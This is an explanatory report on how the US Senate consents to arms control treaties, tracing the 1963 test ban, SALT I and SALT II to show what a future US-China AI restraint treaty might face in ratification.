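# US Senate Ratification of Arms Control Treaties and What It Implies for an AI Agreement

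## How the US Senate approves or blocks a treaty

The president negotiates and signs treaties, but Article II, Section 2 of the United States Constitution allows the president to make a treaty only "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", and only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. The president ratifies the treaty after the Senate consents, although people often call the Senate's vote ratification.

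An AI restraint treaty would be a binding agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, that limits the development or use of advanced AI. Like an arms control treaty, it would need the Senate's consent as well as the president's signature. The legislative attorney Stephen Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements* that a treaty becomes binding on the United States only after the Senate has consented by a two-thirds vote. Presidents have signed arms agreements that did not get this consent. The Senate voted down the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, and it never voted on SALT II, a 1979 agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. Whether an AI treaty would fare better depends on which senators hold the deciding votes and what they want in exchange.

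### Sixty-seven votes, or somewhat fewer

Consent to a treaty requires two-thirds of the senators who vote, not two-thirds of the whole membership. If all 100 senators vote, it takes 67 votes, but if three are absent, it takes 65. An opponent who stays away therefore helps the treaty, though less than one who changes sides.

When every senator votes, 34 are enough to defeat a treaty (the blocking third). Seventeen states have that many senators between them, and they can be small states. *Treaties' End* (Hathaway 2008), which argues against the two-thirds rule, calculated that senators representing about 8 percent of the population could block a treaty, compared with at least 14 percent in 1788. The 8 percent figure covers the eighteen least populous states, one more than the blocking third needs. This is a limiting case, because the smallest states are unlikely to all vote together. Wyoming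 and Vermont, the two smallest, seldom agree.

Hathaway's other measure is closer to how a blocking third would form. It uses scores that scholars of Congress give senators based on their votes, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the 2005–07 Congress, the fifty-first most liberal senator scored 0.217 and the sixty-seventh scored 0.433. To reach two-thirds, a president who started with liberal support therefore had to persuade a senator whose score was about twice that of the senator needed for an ordinary majority. Hathaway grants that votes on international agreements need not follow ideology.

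### From signature to ratification

After the United States signs a treaty, the president sends it to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the current guide from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the steps that follow. The committee can report the treaty to the full Senate favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation, or it can decline to act.

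Only the Foreign Relations Committee drafts the resolution of ratification, the text the Senate votes on, according to *The Basics of Treaty Ratification in the U.S. Senate* (2010), a primer from the Council for a Livable World, an arms control advocacy group. Other committees hold hearings and pass on their views. In the US Army War College's journal *War Room*, Frank Jones of the college gives particular weight to Armed Services, which often has the technical expertise, and Intelligence, which judges whether the United States could monitor and verify the other side's compliance.

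After a committee reports a treaty, it goes onto the Executive Calendar, the Senate's list of treaties and nominations awaiting action, and must wait there for a day. The majority leader then asks for unanimous consent to take it up, or moves to do so. Senators cannot debate that motion if it is made while the Senate is in ordinary legislative session. They first consider the treaty's text, which they may amend, and then the resolution of ratification. They often agree to skip the first stage.

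Debate on either can continue until the Senate invokes cloture, the procedure for ending it, which takes three-fifths of the senators, normally 60. The threshold was two-thirds until the 1970s (Michigan Public, 2026). After invoking cloture on the resolution, the Senate has 30 hours to finish. A treaty with 67 supporters should easily get 60 votes for cloture, so a filibuster, the practice of blocking a measure by refusing to let debate end, would mostly cause delay. But floor time is scarce, and a majority leader may not want to use a week of it on a treaty.

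The resolution of ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If it passes, the decision returns to the president, who may still decline to ratify. To ratify, the president signs an instrument of ratification, which the United States then exchanges with the other party or deposits with the body the treaty names.

The Senate rarely rejects a treaty outright. Hathaway counted 21 treaties that it had rejected by 2008, 12 of which had majority support. But in January 2008, 48 treaties were still pending, and the oldest was a labor convention the Senate had received in August 1949. No procedure lets a president force a vote.

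The committee chair has the first chance to stall a treaty. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys 2014) notes that the chair decides whether and when to schedule hearings, and when to hold the mark-up, where the committee settles its text. Jesse Helms, who chaired Foreign Relations from 1995 to 2001, was famous for stalling treaties this way, including the test ban treaty. If the committee does report a treaty, the majority leader can still leave it on the calendar. Any treaty the Senate has not finished by the end of a two-year Congress goes back to the committee, which must report it again.

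Unlike a bill, though, which expires at the end of the Congress that fails to pass it, a delayed treaty stays before the Senate until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to return it to the president. Even a rejected treaty can go back to the committee. The president or a successor can therefore wait for a friendlier Senate.

### Reservations, understandings, declarations and conditions

Senators can attach conditions to their consent, so they seldom have to simply accept or reject a treaty. The practice goes back to 1795, when the Senate accepted the Jay Treaty with Great Britain on condition that part of one article, on trade with the West Indies, be suspended. Conditions go by several names, which the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) distinguishes by what they do.

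A reservation changes what the treaty obliges the United States to do, without changing its text. For instance, when the Senate consented to limits on incendiary weapons, it reserved a right to use them where that would reduce civilian casualties. An understanding specifies what a term means. In a convention on nuclear terrorism, the Senate read "armed conflict" as excluding riots and internal disturbances. Declarations express the Senate's opinion on policy or specify the treaty's standing in American courts. A condition in the narrow sense usually requires the president to do something, such as certify a fact to the Senate, report to it, or consult its committees.

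Whatever the Senate calls a condition, other governments may treat it as a reservation if it alters an obligation. In a treaty between two countries, a reservation is rather like a counter-offer because, as Mulligan notes, it requires the other party's acceptance. An amendment to the treaty's text goes further and obliges the president to reopen negotiations.

Senators who plan to vote against a treaty may still spend weeks negotiating the wording of the resolution, because the resolution as a whole needs a two-thirds vote but each condition needs only a simple majority. A president who wants to ratify the treaty must accept every condition. An opponent who cannot find 33 allies to block a treaty may still find 50 colleagues to support a condition. Supporters of the treaty have reason to agree, since the same condition may reassure a wavering colleague. Opponents could also use this rule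 to block a treaty, if 51 senators attach a reservation that the other government is certain to refuse. The treaty's supporters therefore need a dependable majority well before the final vote.

These incentives can produce long resolutions. According to the Council for a Livable World, the resolution for the 2002 Moscow Treaty on American and Russian nuclear warheads was longer than the treaty itself.

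Many commentators hold that conditions must relate to the treaty they accompany, but senators can bargain for other things outside the resolution. These side-payments are money, weapons programs, policies or political favors that are given to win votes and are not part of the treaty's terms. Jones cites senators of both parties who used their votes on SALT II to press President Jimmy Carter for more defense spending.

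Buys doubts that conditions have made treaties easier to pass. The United States attached conditions to 11 or 12 percent of the multilateral treaties it joined in the 1960s and 1970s and to 34 percent in the 2000s, yet the number it joined fell from 105 in the 1990s to 62 in the 2000s. These figures exclude bilateral treaties, which include many arms agreements, and the fall had other possible causes, such as the turn toward security after the attacks of September 2001. They are still some evidence against the idea that a Senate free to add conditions will consent to most treaties.

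### Agreements that need no two-thirds vote

Presidents can also make binding international agreements without a two-thirds Senate vote. These are called executive agreements, and they make up more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements, according to an estimate Mulligan cites. One kind, the congressional-executive agreement, needs approval from ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress; the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) is the usual example. A political commitment, such as the Helsinki Accords of 1975, is a promise between governments that is not legally binding and needs no vote in Congress.

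The United States has mostly used treaties for arms control, although Congress approved one of the 1972 SALT I agreements by simple majorities. A 1961 statute generally bars the executive from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments except by treaty or legislation. The Senate has taken a narrower view, declaring when it consented to several arms treaties that it would consider agreements imposing such limits only as treaties.

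Courts have not settled which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it should have been submitted as one, a federal appeals court held that this was a political question, which judges should not decide. Scholars also disagree. According to Mulligan, John Yoo counts arms control among the subjects that require a treaty, while Bruce Ackerman and David Golove regard the congressional-executive agreement as a complete alternative.

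A congressional-executive agreement moves through Congress as legislation, so unless Congress has provided a special procedure, its supporters need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, only seven fewer than a treaty needs when all 100 senators vote. The agreement must also pass the House. The 60-vote requirement is only a Senate rule, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Frustrations Spur New Attack on Chamber's Signature Rule* (2026) describes dislike of it in both parties and a failed attempt in February to have it enforced differently. Weakening the rule would make congressional-executive agreements easier to pass, but a treaty would still need two-thirds in its final vote because the Constitution requires it.

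### Why the framers chose two-thirds

The rule grew out of a dispute over the Mississippi. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, a treaty needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states. In the mid-1780s Spain, which controlled the river's mouth, offered trade concessions if the United States would give up navigation there for twenty-five years. The northern states had a majority and stood to gain from the trade, but southern states, whose commerce and westward settlement depended on the river, blocked the deal. Hathaway argues that the South would not have accepted a new constitution without a similar veto.

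The convention of 1787 considered weaker and stronger versions of the two-thirds requirement. James Madison's notes, in Teaching American History's *Saturday, September 8*, record that James Wilson of Pennsylvania wanted to remove it, but only Delaware voted to do so. A proposal to require a majority of the whole Senate instead lost by six states to five. The delegates also removed the draft's exemption for peace treaties, although Wilson warned that a minority could then keep a war going against the majority's wishes.

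The framers also rejected a requirement of two-thirds of all senators, whether present or not. Hamilton defended that choice in *Federalist No. 75* in 1788, arguing that because members were often absent, such a rule would in many cases have amounted to requiring unanimity. He conceded that any requirement above a majority tends to "subject the sense of the majority to that of the minority". He thought the House was too large and changeable for treaty-making, which called for secrecy and steadiness.

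The best modern argument for the rule is that a bad treaty is harder to undo than a bad statute. Michael Ramsey writes in the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause* (2025) that the framers recognized that Congress can repeal a bad statute, while a bad treaty goes on binding the country. He says they wanted most of the country to stand to gain before it took on such an obligation. Ramsey's own account suggests that this argument has lost some force, because modern presidents claim the power to withdraw from treaties on their own authority, at least where the treaty's terms or international law permit it. President Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan that way, and the Supreme Court left his decision standing.

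Beach (2021), in *The Good of Each of the Parts*, accepts that a high bar made sense when the framers feared that a majority of states might take a treaty's benefits and leave the burdens to the rest. But he concludes that this regional tension has long since dissipated and the bar is now too high. Hathaway adds that the bar also deters presidents from attempting some treaties, an effect that does not show up in a count of rejected treaties. Representative Estes Kefauver told the House in 1945 that fear of rejection "prevents desirable treaties from being conceived". Hathaway admits that nobody can measure this effect, since nobody knows which agreements presidents would otherwise have tried to make.

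## The 1963 test ban and the 1972 SALT I agreements

Two early Senate decisions on nuclear arms set a pattern of pairing limits on some weapons with support for others. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy won the Senate's consent to a ban on most nuclear tests after promising to keep testing underground. In 1972, President Richard Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles and missile defenses, and his defense secretary said he could not support them unless Congress paid for new weapons.

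### The test ban and its four safeguards

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits them underground, as long as the radioactive debris stays inside the testing country's borders. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests too, but they can look like earthquakes from a distance, so the United States insisted on inspecting suspicious events on Soviet soil. Moscow would accept at most two or three inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, and Washington wanted more. The two governments and Britain settled for the narrower ban, which they negotiated within ten days in July 1963.

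Many senators looked to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, for a judgment on the treaty. The chiefs testified that it had military disadvantages but that they could accept it if the government adopted four safeguards:

- a comprehensive and continuing program of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories, with programs that would keep good scientists in them;
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the country needed them;
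- better means of monitoring the treaty, detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Kennedy committed himself to the four safeguards in a letter. He agreed to write it on September 9, the day the Senate opened its debate, when he met with the party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, according to a wire report in Papers Past's *Senate Begins Debate*. In it he offered the Senate "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on all four, beginning with a promise that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward" with all the staff, equipment and money it required. The letter also addressed the fear that the treaty would prevent the United States from using nuclear weapons in a war. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, cited the letter to show that it would not, in the floor debate reproduced in the CIA's *Nuclear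 Test Ban Treaty*.

A letter had an advantage over a reservation because it gave the Soviet government nothing to accept or refuse. The safeguards concerned only what the United States would do within the treaty's limits. But the letter did not bind later presidents, and Congress would have to fund the safeguards every year.

Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* records that the Senate consented by 80 votes to 19 on September 24, about two weeks after the debate opened. The safeguards did not persuade the treaty's firmest critics. Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and John Stennis, who chaired the subcommittee that had examined the treaty's military effects, both voted no. The safeguards probably mattered more to senators like Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat who pressed the chiefs to spell them out and then voted yes. With 99 senators voting, the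 treaty needed 66 votes, so it had 14 to spare and might have passed without the letter. It is much less clear that it would have passed if the chiefs had testified against it.

The government kept the promise to test underground. The United States carried out about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1969, roughly twice its average for 1951 to 1958. It conducted more than 1,000 tests before it stopped in 1992. About two-thirds of them came after the treaty, and all of those were underground.

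Judging by these numbers, the treaty seems to have moved the competition underground, and the safeguards seem to have helped. The treaty only allowed underground tests, while Kennedy's letter committed the government to a vigorous program of them. The letter also gave the weapons laboratories a promise they could cite whenever Congress considered their budgets.

But the exemption for underground tests predated the safeguards. The negotiators had accepted it in Moscow because they could not agree on inspections. The National Security Archive (2003) also points to pressure for testing on both sides, which had ended an earlier moratorium and then shaped the treaty. Without the safeguards, both countries would very likely have gone on testing underground, though perhaps less often. The treaty did little to restrain the design of new warheads, but it did achieve the more limited aim of reducing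 fallout. The four nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, but the three that signed the treaty have not tested in the atmosphere since. If the chiefs' support was necessary for that result, the safeguards were worth accepting.

### Why SALT I went to Congress in two parts

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and prohibited a nationwide defense. It had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range offensive missiles for five years while the two governments negotiated a more complete agreement.

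The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers. The State Department (1972) gave these figures when it sent the agreements to Nixon:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, built or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed before older launchers must go | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed, after replacing older launchers | 710 | 950 |
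| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 38 percent more land- and sea-based missile launchers than the United States. But it did not count bombers or limit how many warheads each missile carried, and the United States was ahead in both.

Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate, which consented in August by 88 votes to 2. He sent the Interim Agreement to both houses as a joint resolution, which passes by ordinary majorities and becomes law when the president signs it. In his letter to Nixon, Secretary of State William Rogers explained the difference by saying that the Interim Agreement was limited in scope and time and was meant to hold only until the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty. He did not mention votes, and the eventual majorities suggest that Nixon had enough of them.

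Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 made it hard for Nixon to bypass Congress altogether. It barred any action under any law that would "obligate the United States to disarm or to reduce or to limit" its armed forces or armaments, except through the treaty-making power or further legislation by Congress. The joint resolution qualified as further legislation.

Congress rewrote the provision in 1994. It is now section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, and it applies to obligations that would reduce or limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", a phrase that was not in the original. The section still allows either a treaty or legislation and does not specify when each is required.

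In June 1972 Nixon's lawyers had to decide whether he could observe the SALT limits before Congress voted on them. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972) concluded that he could. It read Section 33 narrowly, as meant to stop a president from limiting arms alone, and reasoned that Nixon was not acting alone because he was asking Congress for approval. The opinion acknowledged a technical argument against this reading, that the standstill was arguably an obligation to limit arms based on neither a treaty nor a statute.

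The provision also does not stop a president from making weapons cuts that he or she has not promised another country. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most of the country's shorter-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships and invited Moscow to respond in kind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia*, he did not consult Congress or tell it beforehand. Congress can still use its control over spending to limit such cuts. From fiscal 1998, it barred spending on cuts to the levels in START II, a 1993 treaty with Russia, until that treaty took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001).

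The meaning of "armaments" is also uncertain. The U.S. Code defines arms control as covering "armed forces and armaments of all kinds", so the law reaches well beyond nuclear weapons. It would presumably cover a binding limit on a military AI system. The text gives little indication of whether it would cover a limit on a commercial AI model that no armed service owns but that might have military uses.

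### How far the 1972 precedent goes

The Interim Agreement is the main precedent for approving a nuclear arms agreement by ordinary majorities. Bruce Ackerman and Oona Hathaway relied on it in *How to swing arms control* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) when they urged President Barack Obama to send his new agreement with Russia to both houses. They also argued that the 1961 act leaves the choice of route to the president. The act names both routes, but section 2573 does not specify who chooses between them.

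The Justice Department gave the two-house route some further support in 1996, when it advised that Congress could authorize executive agreements that change obligations under an arms control treaty. But presidents have seldom used that route. Ackerman and Hathaway acknowledged that every president since Nixon had used treaties for the major nuclear accords, and Obama did the same.

The 1972 precedent is also weaker than it looks. The Interim Agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did, so a third of the Senate could have stopped both by defeating the treaty. The Interim Agreement was also limited to five years, and its sponsors presented it as a step toward a treaty. A determined third of the Senate could have blocked the joint resolution too, because ending a filibuster in 1972 took two-thirds of the senators voting. No one has yet used a joint resolution for a permanent nuclear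 arms agreement that a third of the Senate firmly opposed.

### Jackson's demand for equal numbers

The House passed the joint resolution on August 18 by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* (1972). The Senate took longer, mainly because Jackson objected to the higher Soviet numbers. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had been closely involved in planning for the talks, had supported that objection in testimony to the Armed Services Committee in July. Van Cleave (1972) set out the critics' case that the agreement let the Soviet Union keep more launchers and more payload, the weight its missiles could carry. The record lists only two senators at that session, Stennis and Jackson.

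The administration answered that American technology made up for the difference. Jackson did not think the advantage would last. "You cannot freeze technology," he said in a press account printed in the Congressional Record (1972), and he argued that technology could not substitute for numbers in a permanent treaty. If Soviet engineers learned to put several warheads on each missile, a country with more and larger missiles could end up with more warheads.

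Jackson's amendment urged the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. According to the same account, the administration moved toward his position only after the Foreign Relations Committee had approved the SALT agreements without reservations and Jackson had dropped a harsher proposal that threatened to end the agreement over certain Soviet actions. The amendment left the agreement before the Senate unchanged, so Nixon did not have to renegotiate it, but it gave Jackson an official standard for judging the next one.

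The Senate adopted the amendment on September 14 by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview. That was short of two-thirds, but an amendment to a joint resolution needs only a simple majority, as does a condition on a treaty. The House accepted the Senate's version eleven days later by 308 votes to 4, and Nixon signed it on September 30. In the final text, Congress also said that the success of the agreements depended on a vigorous program of research, development and modernization, so it endorsed both the freeze and the building of new weapons in the same law.

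### Laird's price

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had made the connection more bluntly. On June 6, less than two weeks after the signing in Moscow, he told reporters that he could not support the SALT agreements if Congress rejected money for the new Trident missile submarine, known until then as the Undersea Long-range Missile System (ULMS), and other offensive weapons. He also wanted the B-1 bomber.

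Nixon wanted the same weapons but disliked the threat. A White House tape from later that month, transcribed in the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*, records him discussing it with Rogers and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. Nixon thought Laird's linkage would start a fight with "the Fulbright-types", senators who favored arms control and doubted the need for new weapons. Rogers also worried that Jackson, on the other side, might ask the Senate to wait for the defense budget before voting on the agreements. They decided to say publicly that the agreements and the weapons each deserved support on their own merits.

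The distinction was partly for show. Nixon remarked that Laird had been "talking to his constituency", and told Rogers that they should support the submarine, the bomber and the other programs. Laird's statement showed conservatives that the administration would keep building, while the official line meant liberals did not have to endorse a trade. Only two senators voted against the ABM Treaty, so it is hard to identify anyone whose vote the programs changed. The programs may have done more to keep Laird and the chiefs from opposing the agreements. Such opposition would have made Jackson's objections more dangerous.

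The military also influenced the terms of the ABM Treaty, with a poor result. One of the two permitted sites was for defending the national capital, which Kissinger called "one major mistake" in the negotiation. He said the chiefs and Laird had pressed for the Washington site, and Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would fund it. Otherwise, he said, the United States could have kept a site it was already building at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Congress never funded the Washington site.

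### Restraint, or competition in other weapons

The best evidence that SALT I restrained the arms race is the ABM Treaty. Neither country built a nationwide missile defense during the three decades before the United States withdrew. The Interim Agreement also capped the Soviet force, which was still growing, unlike the American one. The White House's *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972) emphasized that the deal interrupted the momentum of Soviet programs and left American ones alone. If Laird's support depended on Trident and the B-1, those programs helped secure a real limit.

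The United States may have given up little in SALT I. On the June tape Nixon said that Congress would not have funded a larger missile defense or a crash program of offensive weapons anyway. He recalled that missile defense had once passed by a single vote, and concluded that on offensive weapons "we're not giving away anything there". He added that one could not say this in testimony. Nixon had reasons to play down the concessions, since he had been using this argument to reassure Republican leaders. But the White House briefing notes also state that Congress would never have approved the full missile defense system.

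The competition moved from launchers to warheads. The United States was already fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that the number of American missiles had not changed since 1967, but MIRVs were increasing the number of warheads. The Interim Agreement did not prohibit this, since it let both sides modernize and replace their missiles. A silo that had held a single-warhead Minuteman could take a Minuteman III with three warheads and still count as one launcher. According to the Defense Department's official history, by the time James Schlesinger became defense secretary in 1973, the Navy was completing its deployment of the multiple-warhead Poseidon missile and the Air Force was installing Minuteman III. Trident and the B-1 were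 in development.

Senator Edmund Muskie, a Maine Democrat, argued that it made no sense to keep funding the new weapons. In a speech in the Congressional Record, he told the Senate that engineers had designed many of them to get through a large missile defense, and that because the ABM Treaty had just ruled one out, the reason for the weapons was largely gone. Supporters of the programs could answer that Trident would also make American submarines harder to find, and that a country negotiating a longer-lasting treaty needed something to trade.

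SALT I did not necessarily cause the shift, and the programs probably would have gone ahead without it. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs before the agreements, and Nixon wanted the new submarine whatever happened in the talks. In an earlier conversation published by the Office of the Historian, he asked whether a SALT deal would end ULMS. Kissinger said no, but warned that they would have "a tougher time". His remark suggests that an arms agreement gave Congress a reason to cut the submarine, and that Laird's demand may have made the cut harder by tying the two together.

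The protection was uneven. President Carter stopped production of the B-1 in 1977, the year the Interim Agreement was due to expire. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate*, he said he would have gone ahead if he had seen the bomber as simply a bargaining chip with the Soviets. President Ronald Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981. The Navy commissioned the first Trident submarine that year, and the class was still in service decades after the five-year freeze ended.

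## SALT II, signed in 1979 and never voted on

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. Over the following months, Carter announced how he would base a new missile and agreed to spend much more on defense, partly to win over senators. On January 3, 1980, about a week after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay its debate. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but both countries kept to most of its limits until 1986.

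The treaty set equal overall ceilings for the two countries, as the 1972 Jackson amendment had called for. Each could have a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower ceilings for missiles that carried several warheads. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle 200 to 250 weapons, according to *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker 1980), an Air Force colonel's paper for a State Department seminar. The treaty was to run through 1985, and a shorter-term protocol restricted mobile land-based missiles and longer-range cruise missiles.

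### Where senators stood in the summer of 1979

The Senate had given an early sign of trouble in 1977, when it confirmed Paul Warnke, Carter's choice for chief arms negotiator, by 58 votes to 40. Warnke's critics doubted that he would be tough enough with Moscow. Their 40 votes were six more than they would need to defeat a treaty, as Platt (1982) pointed out in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*. By the spring of 1979 many senators had still not committed themselves. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, put "30 or 35 in the iffy column", according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*.

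Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, led a group of 23 senators who prepared to manage the floor debate for the treaty. On the Foreign Relations Committee, the administration could count on eight of the fifteen members to oppose any change that would reopen the negotiations, according to *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied for arms control. The eight included the chairman, Frank Church, and two Republicans, Jacob Javits and Charles Percy.

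Henry Jackson led the opposition on the right, even though the treaty had the equal ceilings he had demanded. The administration had courted him from the start. It used several of his ideas in the proposal it took to Moscow in March 1977 and kept his choice, General Edward Rowny, on the negotiating team. Platt argues that courting him did more harm than good. The Soviet government rejected the March proposal, and critics then used it as the standard by which they found every later draft inadequate. Rowny went on to oppose the treaty.

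The former negotiator Paul Nitze campaigned against SALT II with the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that warned of growing Soviet power. President Carter's team thought the treaty would lead Congress to approve new strategic weapons, according to Cornell University Press' *The Nitze Scenario*, while Nitze thought a modest deal would weaken support for them and lead to worse bargains later.

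Howard Baker, the Republican leader, was more likely than Jackson to be won over. He had voted for the Panama Canal treaties in 1978, which did him some political harm, and Platt estimates that he could have influenced eight to ten moderate Republicans. But Carter campaigned for Baker's opponent that year, and in the spring of 1979 the administration declined Baker's offer to mediate with skeptical senators. By late 1979 Baker was running for president as an opponent of the treaty. Platt concedes that Baker's presidential ambitions might have kept him from voting for it anyway.

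Several liberal senators thought the treaty was too weak. George McGovern, a South Dakota Democrat, complained that when it expired both sides would have more than three times as many nuclear warheads as before SALT began. He told the Senate that the country was getting "both a SALT treaty and arms escalation", and he made his vote depend on a clear plan for reductions in the next agreement, SALT III. Platt thinks the administration weakened support from McGovern, Mark Hatfield, William Proxmire and others by presenting SALT II as a modest step.

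Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, was the most important undecided senator. Colleagues and staff described him to Croker as essentially neutral on the treaty. Nunn did not much mind the provisions that angered other critics, but mainly wanted more defense spending. In July 1979 he suggested that his vote depended on annual increases of 4 to 5 percent after inflation.

### A missile, a brigade and an offer of 3 percent

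Carter was poorly placed to reassure Nunn. He had campaigned in 1976 on cutting $5 billion to $7 billion from the defense budget (Oyos 1996, *Jimmy Carter and SALT II*). He canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977 and later decided against deploying the neutron bomb. By the spring of 1979 his administration was promoting the treaty and defense spending together. It argued that the country needed the planned increases with or without SALT, and would need many more without it (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*).

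The MX, a land-based missile that could carry ten warheads, was the largest of the new programs. Carter approved its full development in June 1979, shortly before he went to Vienna. On September 7 he announced that the Air Force would move 200 MX missiles among a much larger number of shelters, so that a Soviet attacker would not know which shelters to hit. The plan was a response to more accurate Soviet missiles, which threatened the older American ones in fixed silos. It also gave hesitant senators evidence that the treaty would not stop the United States from building new weapons.

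The MX missile fit awkwardly with an arms treaty because each side had to be able to count the other's launchers, and the Air Force was proposing to hide its own. Officials kept reviewing the design to make sure the number of launchers could be verified. They also asked whether the United States could accept the Soviets having the same system, as Molander, Thomson and Ermath (1980) noted in *Memorandum From Roger Molander, James Thomson, and Fritz Ermath*, written for Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

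On the day he announced the MX plan, Carter also had to talk to reporters about Cuba. A week earlier, the State Department had said it had confirmed that a Soviet combat unit was there. The brigade had been on the island for years and was unrelated to SALT II, but it gave the treaty's opponents a fresh example of Soviet conduct that Carter seemed unable to change.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the budget director, James McIntyre, told Carter in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown* that senators whose votes the treaty needed were already asking for more defense spending, and that the news from Cuba had emboldened the critics. They nevertheless advised him to hold defense spending to 3 percent real growth, the figure he had already promised the NATO allies. Nunn seemed flexible about the numbers, and they thought a larger increase would make it harder to resist demands for domestic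 spending.

Carter took their advice. He sent Congress a message on the defense budget on September 11. At a morning meeting two days later, he told a group of senators that he would ask for 3 percent in fiscal 1981, which began in October 1980. That evening he spent more than an hour alone with Nunn. No record of their conversation seems to have survived. At this point Carter was offering Nunn little more than an assurance that he would keep an earlier promise.

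### The Foreign Relations Committee votes 9 to 6

The Foreign Relations Committee began its mark-up on October 15. It sorted proposed conditions into those that concerned only the American government, those that the president would formally communicate to Moscow, and those that required explicit Soviet agreement. Senators called the most damaging proposals in the last category "killer" amendments, because the Soviet government was likely to refuse them.

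The administration defeated the amendments it feared most. One would have counted each Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the treaty left out of its ceilings, as three-quarters of a strategic weapon. But the committee adopted a reservation requiring Moscow to agree that its written assurances about the Backfire were legally binding. FAS thought Carter might later accept a few other changes of this kind to win votes, after checking privately that the Soviets would tolerate them.

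The Backfire bomber had become important largely because voters could understand it. It could reach the United States, at least on a one-way mission, though most analysts expected the Soviet Union to use it in Europe and at sea. In his statement, Brezhnev promised not to give the bomber an intercontinental capability, which American experts believed it already had. The copy the committee received had no Russian signature. Croker regarded the Backfire as a marginal strategic threat and still supported the treaty, but he found that senators could explain a vote against SALT II more easily by citing the bomber than by citing the arcane rules on missile warheads.

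McGovern's demand was easier to meet than Nunn's. On November 1 the committee unanimously approved a declaration, which he had written with the Republican John Chafee, urging the president to seek yearly reductions in SALT III. The declaration cost no money and did not bind later Senates, but it was hard to reconcile with the MX. It asked for exceptional efforts to reduce land-based missiles with several warheads and for limits on new types of weapons, while Carter was using the MX, a new land-based missile with ten warheads, to reassure other senators.

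The committee sent the treaty to the full Senate in November by a vote of 9 to 6, with Glenn among the Democrats who opposed it. That was 60 percent in favor, short of the two-thirds the treaty would need on the floor. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, had announced his support in late October and at the time expected a vote before the end of the year, according to *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979).

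### The Armed Services Committee and the price of 5 percent

The Foreign Relations Committee had exclusive authority over the treaty. The Armed Services Committee at first planned only to hold hearings, but its members who opposed the treaty decided to go further. In late 1979 opponents leaked a draft staff report, and Armed Services then voted 10 to 0 to issue a report critical of the treaty. The other seven members, including Nunn and Carl Levin of Michigan, voted "present", arguing that a report intruded on the work of Foreign Relations.

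The draft was especially harsh on the Backfire promise, which it called "an assurance that does not assure". It advised against making the promise part of the treaty, because that would suggest that only its legal form was at fault. Jackson and the Texas Republican John Tower presented the report to the press as the committee's view, and the seven objected. The report was the judgment of only ten senators, but the two committees had no members in common, so sixteen senators had now publicly opposed the treaty or backed a critical report on it, nearly half of the 34 needed to block it in a full Senate.

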